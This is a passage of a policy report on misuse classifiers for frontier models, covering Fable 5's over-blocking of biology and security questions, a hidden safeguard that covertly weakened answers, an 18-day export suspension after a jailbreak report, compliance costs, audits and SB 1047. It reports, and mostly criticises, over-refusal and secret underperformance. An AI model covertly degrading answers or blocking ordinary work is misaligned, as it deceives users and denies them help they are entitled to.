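Okonkwo and colleagues found no sign that Opus 4.8 had answered any refused question, and thought this conflicted with Anthropic's description of the fallback. The more likely explanation is that they used the API, where, according to Anthropic, customers have to set up the fallback themselves. In Anthropic's apps, the fallback would have meant that many of these errors did little harm, since Opus 4.8 got 95.0% of the licensing questions right, while Fable 5 got 96.6% of those it answered. A customer who had built medical software on the API without setting up a fallback would have received no answer to the refused questions.

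An informal test by seconds0, whose identity is unclear, supports the same conclusion. Fable 5 blocked all 15 high-school biology questions and 11 of 15 virology questions, but no questions in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Fifteen questions per subject is a small sample, but the result fits Anthropic's admission that it launched the model with almost all biology blocked. NDTV Profit reported that one user couldn't get an explanation of how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, and the test suggests that this was typical.

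The evidence from security researchers is more limited. Khera said routine terms such as CVEs (entries in a public catalogue of known software flaws) often triggered the fallback, but SecurityWeek quotes no counts from him. The testing company Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, though Anthropic may have meant to block some of them. Another testing company, Artificial Analysis, saw fallbacks on about 8% of tasks in a much broader set, mostly in science.

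### A safeguard that users could not see

The fastest reversal concerned a safeguard on requests for help with advanced AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that critics found it in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card. Anthropic had designed Fable 5 to answer these requests less effectively without letting users know. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

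The critics included people who usually support safety measures. Dean Ball, who advocates private certification for AI developers, called it "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it "appalling" to lose access to leading models for his research in this way. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else.

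Anthropic apologised the day after launch and made the safeguard visible. Anthropic still blocks a narrow set of AI-development requests, but its help page now lists the category, and users can see when they get a fallback. The company also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

Hiding this safeguard from users made it much harder to correct, because they can't report a false positive they don't know about. They may instead conclude that the model is bad at the task. A law that requires misuse classifiers could reasonably also require developers to notify users of each block. Notices help attackers find the threshold, but Anthropic already accepted that risk for biology and cybersecurity, where it considered the danger greater.

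### Suspension and return

On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter barred the company from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 anywhere in the world without a licence, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic disobeyed. The ban extended to the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

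The order didn't mention a required error rate or safety tool, and Lutnick gave no details of his concern. Anthropic traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic argued that this was routine defensive work. It said that every other model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in playing down the finding.

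The government has given a much vaguer account. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). He said another part of the department carries out such evaluations. He also confirmed that the order had not gone through an interagency review and said the law didn't require one.

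Lutnick cited two legal powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that its product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick applied this regulation to foreign nationals from every country.

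It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export, because the user receives an answer, not the model. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, and Congress has been considering a bill that would give the department power over such access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* expects the government to reply that a competitor could copy the model's abilities through distillation, but calls this unconvincing. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the regulations don't treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order.

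The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The controls had lasted 18 days, and the public could use Fable 5 again on 1 July.

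By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its account, blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. That figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't measure how many other dangerous requests got through. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic says government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

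Anthropic also promised to give government officials earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and supply computing power for government tests. Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. The original order had not required any of this, but these promises and the new classifier helped to end it. The government therefore obtained something close to a mandate for one company without a statute.

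The dispute was hard to settle partly because there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. They would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon technique would score very low on what it adds to an attacker's abilities. Without such a scale, a regulator could treat almost any false negative as grounds for a shutdown, and no existing classifier can avoid them entirely.

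The suspension also gave developers a strong reason to block too much. Anthropic lost 18 days of access to its two best models because of a single reported false negative, while far more false positives had brought it complaints and bad publicity. A company that expects this treatment will widen its safety margin, as Anthropic did with its cybersecurity classifier.

### The August revision

Anthropic made its biology classifier less restrictive, by contrast. On 6 August, about two months after the launch, it introduced a retrained version with more detailed rules about which requests were harmless. In the company's own testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products, so people could expect far fewer interruptions when they asked about symptoms, laboratory results or biology homework.

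The 85% figure measures the drop in all fallbacks, including correct ones, so it is very weak evidence about false negatives. Suppose users send 1,000 biology requests, ten of them dangerous, and the old classifier flags all 1,000. An 85% cut leaves 150 flags. Those might include all ten dangerous requests or only seven, and the reported improvement would be the same.

Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it didn't publish the false-negative rate in its announcement, which is the number a regulator would most need. Narrowing a classifier that blocks nearly everything can hardly reduce the number of dangerous requests it misses, so at best this number could realistically have stayed about the same. That is plausible, because the detailed new rules should help the classifier distinguish homework questions from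 dangerous ones. Outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from more accurate classification and how much from a higher threshold for blocking.

Real use probably made the revision easier. Anthropic asks users to report blocks that seem wrong, and it keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find false positives. It acknowledges that this retention rule "carries real costs for us with customers". A law that relied on learning from use would have to allow for the loss of privacy that comes with keeping this data.

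Fallbacks also became less of a drawback because the replacement model improved. Biology requests that Fable 5 can't answer now go to Opus 5 instead of the older Opus 4.8. Opus 5 has its own cybersecurity classifier, but it triggers less often than Fable 5's, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

### Fable 5.1 and vetted users

Anthropic kept the same categories when it released Fable 5.1. In October it still advised professional biologists not to use either model for research or drug development, because a large share of requests about virology, toxicology and the design of drugs and molecules would trigger a fallback. It also told security professionals to expect high fallback rates. The classifiers scan files, search results and stored memories as well, so an attached document can cause a block.

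Anthropic charges for requests blocked at the outset in biology, distillation and AI development, and says these categories have the lowest false-positive rates. It doesn't charge for such blocks in cybersecurity, so that classifier presumably still has a higher false-positive rate.

Anthropic's main answer for professionals is vetted access, in which it checks who users are and loosens the safeguards for those it approves. Selected cyber defenders have been able to use Mythos 5 since the launch. A Life Sciences Verification Program now gives approved researchers access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with fewer restrictions on biology, though IntuitionLabs describes the programme as invitation-only. Security professionals can apply to a separate programme, but it loosens the safeguards only on Opus.

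Vetting lets a developer set different thresholds for different people. A virologist at a known laboratory is much less likely to be planning an attack than an anonymous user who sends the same request, so the developer can block fewer of the virologist's requests. But students and researchers at small or little-known institutions may struggle to get approval, and an attacker could steal an approved user's account. A legislature that relied on vetting would also have to decide who may refuse an applicant, which Anthropic currently decides for itself.

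### Why Anthropic repaired its classifiers

Developers don't always fix a tool that fails early. OpenAI withdrew its inaccurate detector of AI-written text in 2023. Changing the detector's threshold could only have traded false negatives for false positives, or the reverse. Fable 5's biology classifier had more obvious room for improvement, because Anthropic had made it far broader than necessary in order to launch sooner.

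The two companies also had different commercial incentives. OpenAI could drop its detector and keep selling its models. Anthropic had said it would offer this class of model to the public only with strong safeguards, so dropping the classifiers would have meant either withdrawing Fable 5 or accepting a risk it had publicly called potentially catastrophic. Repairing the classifiers let Anthropic keep the product and win back frustrated customers. It could also update every copy at once, because it hosted the model.

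A mandate could create a similar incentive by barring companies from selling a model without the tool. But a developer that installs a classifier only because the law requires it might repair it selectively, because it would have a commercial reason to reduce false positives, which customers complain about, but much less reason to reduce false negatives. Anthropic adopted its classifiers voluntarily and describes misuse as a serious danger, so its conduct is weak evidence of what a reluctant company would do. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding standards, argues that no existing law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks.

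Anthropic also needed no one's approval to loosen its biology classifier. A regulator with authority over the change might have kept high-school biology blocked for months longer. It might also have insisted on seeing the false-negative rate first.

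## What compliance is estimated to cost, and how far to trust the estimates

Anthropic decided for itself how much to spend on Fable 5's classifiers. When a law requires safety tools, legislators and lobbyists argue about the cost in advance, using estimates that mostly cover staff time and paperwork. By those estimates, the expense would be negligible for a large frontier developer, but they exclude much of what developers are likely to find costly, such as running the tools and releasing a model late.

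### Who has estimated what

In *SB 53* (2025), its analysis of California's frontier AI bill, the Assembly Committee on Appropriations reported that the state Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year to handle incident reports and enforce the law. Planning a public computing cluster would cost the state another $2.5 million. At that point, the bill still required annual outside audits from 2030, a requirement legislators later removed. The committee did not estimate what developers would pay for these audits, which is normal for a committee concerned with the state budget.

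The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated what it would cost developers to comply with a draft of the EU's AI Act that would have made them test their models with outside experts, document them and run a quality management system. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, interviewed people at AI companies and evaluation bodies and used cost figures from other regulated industries, such as cars and medical devices.

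For a model trained with 10^24 computing operations, it assumed that the developer would need five extra people for three months. Three would be operations and legal staff, each paid €200,000 a year, and two would be researchers, each paid €424,906, the highest researcher salary it found. Their pay for the three months would be about €362,500. An outside evaluation would cost €101,162, including a second attempt after one failure. Documentation and quality management would add €360,000, based on figures the European Commission published in 2021, bringing the total to about €824,000. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the size at which California's law starts to apply, longer testing and a more expensive outside evaluation raise the total to about €1.41 million.

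The Future Society calls these costs negligible, at 1.34% of the investment in the smaller model and 0.07% for the larger. These percentages are somewhat low because "investment" includes the full price of chips that a company can reuse for later models. But the shares rise to just 1.9% and 0.6% if only a tenth of the hardware cost is counted toward each model.

The estimate's omissions matter more. The Future Society assumed that companies would continue their existing safety training and testing anyway, and it left out the cost of misuse classifiers, monitoring agents and protecting the weights against theft. It was also campaigning for stricter rules than the negotiators were considering, so it had a reason to prefer a low number, although it assumed high salaries and an unusually demanding draft of the rules.

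Critics of the AI Act use a different estimate. ITPro's *European AI startups risk being "regulated out of existence"* cites European Commission data suggesting that a small or medium-sized business would pay around €300,000 to launch one AI product. Such a business might sell recruitment software, so the figure is a poor guide to what a frontier developer would pay.

*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) estimates the hours needed to comply with New York's RAISE Act by giving the bill to several chatbots and asking each for a figure. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, is a critic of the bill. The version he used included regular outside audits.

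Rinehart had already tried this method in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), on a proposed Commerce Department rule that would require developers of advanced models to report to the government quarterly. The department expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year across as many as 15 companies, or 333 hours each. ChatGPT estimated 280 hours for the first year, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. Rinehart concludes that official estimates are probably too low, but ChatGPT's estimate was below the official figure and Grok's was close to it. The chatbots' estimates for the same rule also differed fourfold, which is more reason to distrust the chatbots than the official figure.

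Trade associations also told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company put the annual cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company. For 333 hours of work, that would be at least $1,700 an hour, so she must have assumed far more hours.

Official estimates of paperwork burdens are often little better than guesses. Rinehart cites a 2018 review of 200 estimates by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Agencies often relied on the judgement of individual analysts. Even when the hours are right, the cost depends on the hourly rate assumed. California estimated that a privacy risk assessment would take a business 120 hours at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. At the $148 an hour that Rinehart quotes for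 outside cybersecurity consultants, the same work would cost $17,760.

### The cost compared with revenue

New York agreed to use the same $500 million revenue threshold as California, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The table compares three costs with that revenue and with a small developer's budget of $10 million a year. Euro amounts are converted at an assumed rate of $1.15 per euro.

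| Estimate | Arithmetic | Cost | Share of $500 million | Share of $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York bill, highest chatbot figure | 2,810 hours × $148 | $416,000 | 0.08% | 4% |
| EU draft, largest model | €1.41 million × 1.15 | $1.6 million | 0.3% | 16% |
| EU draft, if the estimate is ten times too low | $1.6 million × 10 | $16 million | 3% | 160% |

A developer just above the revenue threshold could pay even the $16 million, though the expense would be noticeable, while the small developer would have to close. The threshold therefore protects small companies even if the estimates are badly wrong, and a legislature that removed it would need much better estimates.

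The industry's total cost is also small because few companies are covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten American firms that spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars building frontier systems. If ten firms paid $16 million each, the total would be $160 million. By comparison, California's privacy risk assessment costs only $6,768 per business, but would cost $354 million in total if all 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law had to do one.

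Some of the cost may come from working out whether the law applies at all. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a threshold based on training compute raises questions such as whether to count failed training runs or the computing used to generate training data. Companies would also have a reason to stay just under the threshold, which would give regulators a reason to investigate how they train their models. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this could burden companies substantially without making anyone safer. They prefer a threshold based on the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research, which an accountant can check more easily.

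The fines are small too. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* puts California's at $1 million per violation, less than the estimated cost of complying with the EU draft for one large model. A company that cared only about money might choose not to comply and risk a single fine, although it could face several fines and bad publicity.

Running the safety tools could easily cost more than the paperwork. Suppose a developer with $500 million in revenue spends half of it on running its models. A classifier with an overhead of 1%, roughly what Anthropic reports for its newest system, would cost $2.5 million a year. One with the first generation's 23.7% overhead would cost $59 million. The estimated cost of a law therefore depends heavily on whether the developer would have run the classifier anyway.

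### The cost of waiting

Delay can cost a developer more than any fee. If the same developer expects a new model to bring in an extra $100 million a year, each week of delay costs about $1.9 million in sales, more than the whole $1.6 million for the EU draft. Some customers will buy later, so part of that revenue is only postponed. But if rivals overtake the model after six months, a four-week delay uses up about 15% of the time in which it sells best.

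The Future Society's assumptions could imply a much longer delay. Its estimate includes three months of extra internal evaluation for the smaller model and more than five for the larger, but counts only the evaluators' salaries for that time. Developers can do much of this testing while training the model or preparing to sell it. If none of the testing overlapped with that work, a five-month delay would cost the developer in this example over $40 million in sales, at least 25 times the estimated cost of compliance.

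Anthropic seems to take delay very seriously, since it launched Fable 5 with an overbroad biology classifier instead of waiting for a better one.

A delay of unknown length is even harder to manage, because the company can't plan its staff, marketing or computing power around it. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026) claims that the Trump administration was by then regularly blocking frontier model releases on unspecified criteria. ARI wants binding federal standards, so it has a reason to stress how arbitrary the alternative is. Under ARI's proposal, an emergency order to halt a model would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. A developer might reasonably prefer that to an informal process with no deadline, even if the formal rules were stricter.

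The harm from a delay also depends on whether competitors have to wait too. A developer that spends four weeks on compulsory tests loses no ground to a rival that does the same, but it may permanently lose customers to one that doesn't. A queue for assessors can create this disadvantage even when the law treats everyone equally. If four developers finish their models in the same month and only two teams are qualified to assess them, with each assessment taking four weeks, two of the developers will release their models a month after the others for reasons unrelated to safety.

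### Too few qualified auditors

Such a queue is plausible. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a thorough audit of a frontier developer would require, and most of it doesn't exist yet. Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, and some of his co-authors work for organisations that test AI models or insure AI companies. They stand to benefit from demand for audits, which makes their admissions about current limits more credible.

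Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Level 1, which they recommend as the minimum for all frontier developers, matches the best current practice. At this level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information, take less on trust and examine the risks of the company as a whole, including models it uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon.

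Levels 3 and 4 would require auditors to check still more of the company's claims. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say that neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet, and call for research and trial audits to make them feasible.

Auditors need more access for higher-level audits and for some subjects. They may need to see the model's internal workings, the training process, records of how the company divides its computing power and minutes of safety decisions, and to interview staff. Companies are nervous about showing outsiders this material. One solution is to let only some of the auditors see the most sensitive parts, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. This takes up the developer's staff time as well as the auditor's. The Future Society put the price of an outside evaluation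 at most at about €410,000, but it assumed that the work would come to resemble a routine product audit, so a level 2 audit could cost much more.

The supply of auditors is limited partly because they need to understand AI evaluation, safety, security and corporate governance. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an organisation lacking some of these skills subcontract or join a consortium. They also want people to wait before moving between AI companies and auditing firms. This would protect auditors' independence but reduce the supply further, since many people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them.

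Each developer will also need repeated audits, because a company can change its model or the surrounding software at any time, and an audit's conclusions may be misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want automated monitoring and extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, in addition to periodic deep audits. They would increase the supply of auditors through an accreditation scheme and legal protection for those who act in good faith. They acknowledge that expanding too fast could bring in weak auditors and reduce audits to box-ticking.

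Seven months later, ARI still found no healthy market for independent verification organizations, the outside bodies that would do this work under government supervision. It wants government examiners to do all of the work at first, with private verifiers joining them only in areas of risk where the government certified that enough capacity existed. From then on, each developer would face two examinations in each of five areas, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. For ten developers, that would mean 100 examinations per cycle. ARI expects the government to have enough expertise but too few people to handle the volume. I think ARI is optimistic about expertise, since the government would be hiring from the same small pool.

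### How predictions have compared with actual costs

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared regulators' cost predictions with later studies for 28 rules, mostly on pollution and safety at work. The predicted total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three. The other 11 predictions were roughly right or impossible to judge.

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson's *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), an earlier version of the study, explains the method. They used only regulators' predictions, because industry has a reason to exaggerate. They generally counted a prediction as accurate if the later figure fell within 25% of it. The sample isn't random, because they could include a rule only if somebody had studied its actual cost in detail.

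Many of the total cost estimates were too high because the rules achieved less than regulators expected. Some companies didn't fully comply. After a 1976 rule on coke ovens, for example, industry spent far less than predicted, mainly because many plants fell short of the standard. In other cases, there was less pollution to remove than expected. As Harrington and colleagues put it, "Society pays less, and it gets less." For the two main federal agencies in the study, the predicted cost of each unit of improvement was too low about as often as it was too high.

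Innovation explains much of the rest of the overestimate. In 1986, when the US government first estimated the cost of phasing out ozone-damaging chemicals, nobody could produce the coolant HFC-134a commercially. Within about five years, most new American cars used it in their air conditioning. Regulators seldom allow for such advances, partly because they have to show that companies can comply using existing technology. They overestimated costs most consistently for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits, which reward companies for finding cheaper methods.

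Rulemaking also pushes cost estimates up. Companies complain about estimates that are too low, but nobody has much reason to challenge one that is too high. Regulators often soften a rule at the last minute without recalculating its cost. Industry protests can also delay a rule long enough for engineers to find a cheaper way to comply. The companies' original warning then looks exaggerated, although it might have been accurate if the rule had taken effect at once.

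Cost estimates can be much too low when a rule depends on technology that arrives late. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, summarises 34 comparisons from 24 regulations and finds only a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. Under one exception, a rule requiring renewable fuel, the price of the credits that fuel companies needed rose as much as 1,400% above the government's cost estimate in 2013 and 2014, because advanced biofuels and the equipment to distribute them weren't ready. Speculation probably explains part of the rise. Harrington and colleagues report that a safety device, the extra brake light in the rear window of American cars, also cost about twice what the government had predicted. They left it out of their count because the requirement wasn't an environmental or workplace rule.

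Regulators also find it hard to predict how companies will comply. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) covers 28 studies of 13 US Environmental Protection Agency rules. For nearly 70% of the rules, companies complied in a substantially different way than the agency had expected. Few of the studies measured a rule's total cost, so they are better evidence that predictions are unreliable than that predictions are usually too high.

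### Whether the pattern applies to AI

Some of the reasons for overestimates clearly apply to AI. Classifiers have become much cheaper to run within a year, and laws that let developers write their own safety frameworks leave them free to find cheaper methods. Incomplete compliance is also likely. A developer that promises little in its framework will spend little to keep its promises, and a later study might count that low spending as evidence that the original estimates were too high.

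Other features of AI suggest that the estimates are too low. A power station can use the same scrubber for years, but a developer has to pay for testing again with each new model. The published AI estimates also omit whole categories of cost, as estimates for earlier regulations did. Harrington and colleagues found that American regulators routinely counted equipment and running costs, only sometimes counted waiting time, and didn't count disrupted production or the demands on managers' attention. For a frontier developer, those could be the largest costs.

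How far to trust a cost estimate probably depends most on the type of duty. Large developers can already do everything that a duty to publish a framework requires, so its cost is unlikely to be far higher than predicted. But a duty to pass a level 3 audit by a fixed date would resemble the renewable fuel rule, because it would depend on methods that nobody has yet made to work.

Better estimates will require data from the companies. Fraas and colleagues recommend that regulators plan the later study, and decide what data it will need, when they adopt a rule. For AI, a legislature could ask developers to report what they spent on each duty, how many days each assessment delayed release, and which safety tools they would have used without the law.

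## Who opposed the proposals, on what grounds, and what changed

Cost was only one of the objections to laws requiring AI safety tools, and it seldom seems to have decided the outcome. The fullest record is for California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a month later. It includes successive versions of the bill and letters from both sides, so readers can trace which objections changed the text.

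### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million of computing power. Before training one, a developer had to be able to shut it down promptly and had to adopt a written safety protocol. The protocol had to include tests for whether the model could cause or help cause a "critical harm", and the conditions for a shutdown. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological or similar weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million in damage. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

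From January 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General. A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat could have brought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's current law.

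SB 1047 thus combined a named tool, a required result, a framework of the company's own and disclosure. An earlier version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), was quite different:

| | March 2024 version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing |
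| Before training | Certify under penalty of perjury that dangerous capabilities can be ruled out, or adopt safeguards | Adopt safeguards; no certificate |
| Shutdown capability | Only if the developer can't certify | For every covered model |
| Outside audit | Not compulsory | Every year from 2026 |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency and a nine-member board |
| Largest fine for a first violation | 10% of development cost, excluding labour | 10% of computing cost, and only for harm or imminent threat |

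As the bill progressed, the safety tools became more compulsory but the penalties and the regulator became weaker, so opponents won more concessions on enforcement than on the tools.

### Who took which side

In April 2024 the committee listed 41 supporters, including AI safety groups, small technology companies and an ironworkers' council. The nine opponents it listed were all business associations. No frontier developer appeared on either list, but by August Google, Meta and OpenAI had raised objections, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Eight of California's Democrats in the House of Representatives also opposed the bill, as did the former Speaker, Nancy Pelosi. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) supported the bill, calling it "the bare minimum for effective regulation".

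Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, made his largest concessions in mid-August. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors, explains them. The amendments removed the penalty of perjury and the Frontier Model Division, and limited fines to violations that caused harm or imminent danger. The bill now required developers to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in lawsuits over accidents, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe.

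These changes partly won over Anthropic, which had earlier offered to support the bill only if Wiener amended it. In a letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) described the new version as halfway between the original and what it had asked for. It thought the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, but was not certain. It still disliked the Attorney General's power to seek a court order before any harm had occurred, and worried that badly designed audits would fail to address the main safety questions.

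The other main opponents did not change their position. *Floor Alert* (2024), from the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies, said that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair the bill. It also claimed that developers would be automatically liable for what others did with their models, which was no longer accurate. The amended text required only reasonable care and excluded harms that the developer's model had not materially helped to cause.

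### The veto

Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill selected models by size. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would hold a large model doing something basic to the same strict standards as one making critical decisions. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing.

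He rejected two of the opponents' arguments, that there was no problem to solve and that California should leave national security to Washington. He also said the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe. In his message, he didn't criticise shutdown capability or audits, or mention the cost of compliance.

Newsom's veto message is weak evidence of why he vetoed the bill. In it, he objected to the bill's threshold because smaller models could also be dangerous, but fixing that would require a broader law, which would burden the startups that opponents said they were protecting. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, the kind he had criticised, and applied its main duties only to companies with large revenues. SB 53 also dropped the requirements for audits and a shutdown capability, which he had not criticised in the message.

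### The federal order that came back

President Trump was due to sign an executive order on frontier models on 21 May 2026 but cancelled the signing that day. Lee (2026), in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*, describes the draft as modest. Developers could choose to share a model with the government for up to 90 days before release, and a clearing house would collect software vulnerabilities affecting critical infrastructure. The draft expressly ruled out penalties, licences and compulsory approval.

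According to the commentary *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI spoke to Trump in the hours before the ceremony. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the order unnecessary. OpenAI supported it. Trump said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The timing suggests the calls mattered, but it can't show which ones did or whether Trump already had doubts.

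A similar order, Executive Order 14409, followed in June. It invites companies to submit frontier models up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners (Liu 2026, *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*). It is also voluntary and forbids compulsory licensing, so the clearest difference is the cut from 90 days to 30.

Even that may be a smaller concession than it looks, because the two periods seem to end at different points. If a developer gives a model to trusted partners two months before releasing it publicly, a review that begins 30 days before the partners' release begins three months before the public one. If the developer releases the model to everyone at once, the cut does make the review start later.

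Developers can still feel pressure to accept a voluntary review. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Fable 5 offline, so a company might reasonably volunteer to avoid harsher government action.

Liu also shows how voluntary rules can become binding without a vote in Congress. The government published a voluntary cybersecurity framework in 2014 and required its own agencies to use it in 2017. Its use then spread through government contracts, and several states later gave companies that followed such standards a defence in lawsuits over data breaches. The Obama administration's voluntary privacy principles of 2012 needed a statute to reach private companies. Industry called the 2015 draft bill excessive, consumer groups said it was full of loopholes, and nobody in Congress sponsored it. Liu expects the contracting route to be open for AI because developers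 want government contracts, though it would mainly affect developers for whom those contracts matter.

### "The tools do not work yet"

Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two Democratic members of Congress who had worked on AI legislation for years, made the most serious statement of this objection. They wrote that "AI safety is fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge", that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations behind SB 1047 were badly underdeveloped, and that researchers didn't even agree on definitions. They preferred to prevent biological and chemical attacks through federal controls on the physical materials and equipment. Meta similarly complained in its letter of "standards that do not exist", as quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory.

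The bill's campaign answered in *Setting the Record Straight* that many leading developers had already promised the White House to do this kind of testing. It added that the federal standards agency had published guidance in July 2024, which the bill didn't require anyone to follow. Wiener said developers had made the same promise to foreign governments, according to LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill*.

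A company that promises to run tests may not run them, and the tests may not work. *Three Calls* reports that when researchers scored sixteen companies on their White House commitments two years later, the average was 52%, and eleven scored zero on securing their model weights. Companies evidently didn't do everything they had promised, which strengthens the case for a law but also weakens the claim that the bill merely wrote existing practice into law.

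A better reply is that the bill set no error rate for any tool. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered how its safety protocol compared with those of developers of similar models. If nobody had a good misuse classifier, it would have been hard to fault a developer for lacking one. CalChamber still saw a problem with the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk. It asked whether a developer could ever reasonably release a model if it couldn't rule out misuse by someone else. Courts accept some risk in most products, but they would have had little experience of risks this large and uncertain.

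This objection changed the text. Besides the move to reasonable care, developers now had to record their specific tests before release, rather than list them before training, when they might not know what to test for.

The objection was also stronger in 2024 than it is now, at least for classifiers. Anthropic published its first detailed measurements of them about five months after Lofgren and Eshoo wrote. The objection has weakened less for audits, because the most thorough kinds still aren't feasible. Controls on physical materials wouldn't help against cyberattacks, which the bill also covered.

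### Cost and delay

Opponents of SB 1047 often objected to its cost but gave few figures. CalChamber warned of "high compliance costs" without estimating them. Anthropic, which would have had to pay them, said the burden was feasible for companies like itself. Wiener replied to opponents that the duties applied only to a handful of developers spending over $100 million on a model.

Wiener still made some changes in response to the objection. He dropped the new state division after complaints about overhead, and he reduced the amount on which courts would base fines.

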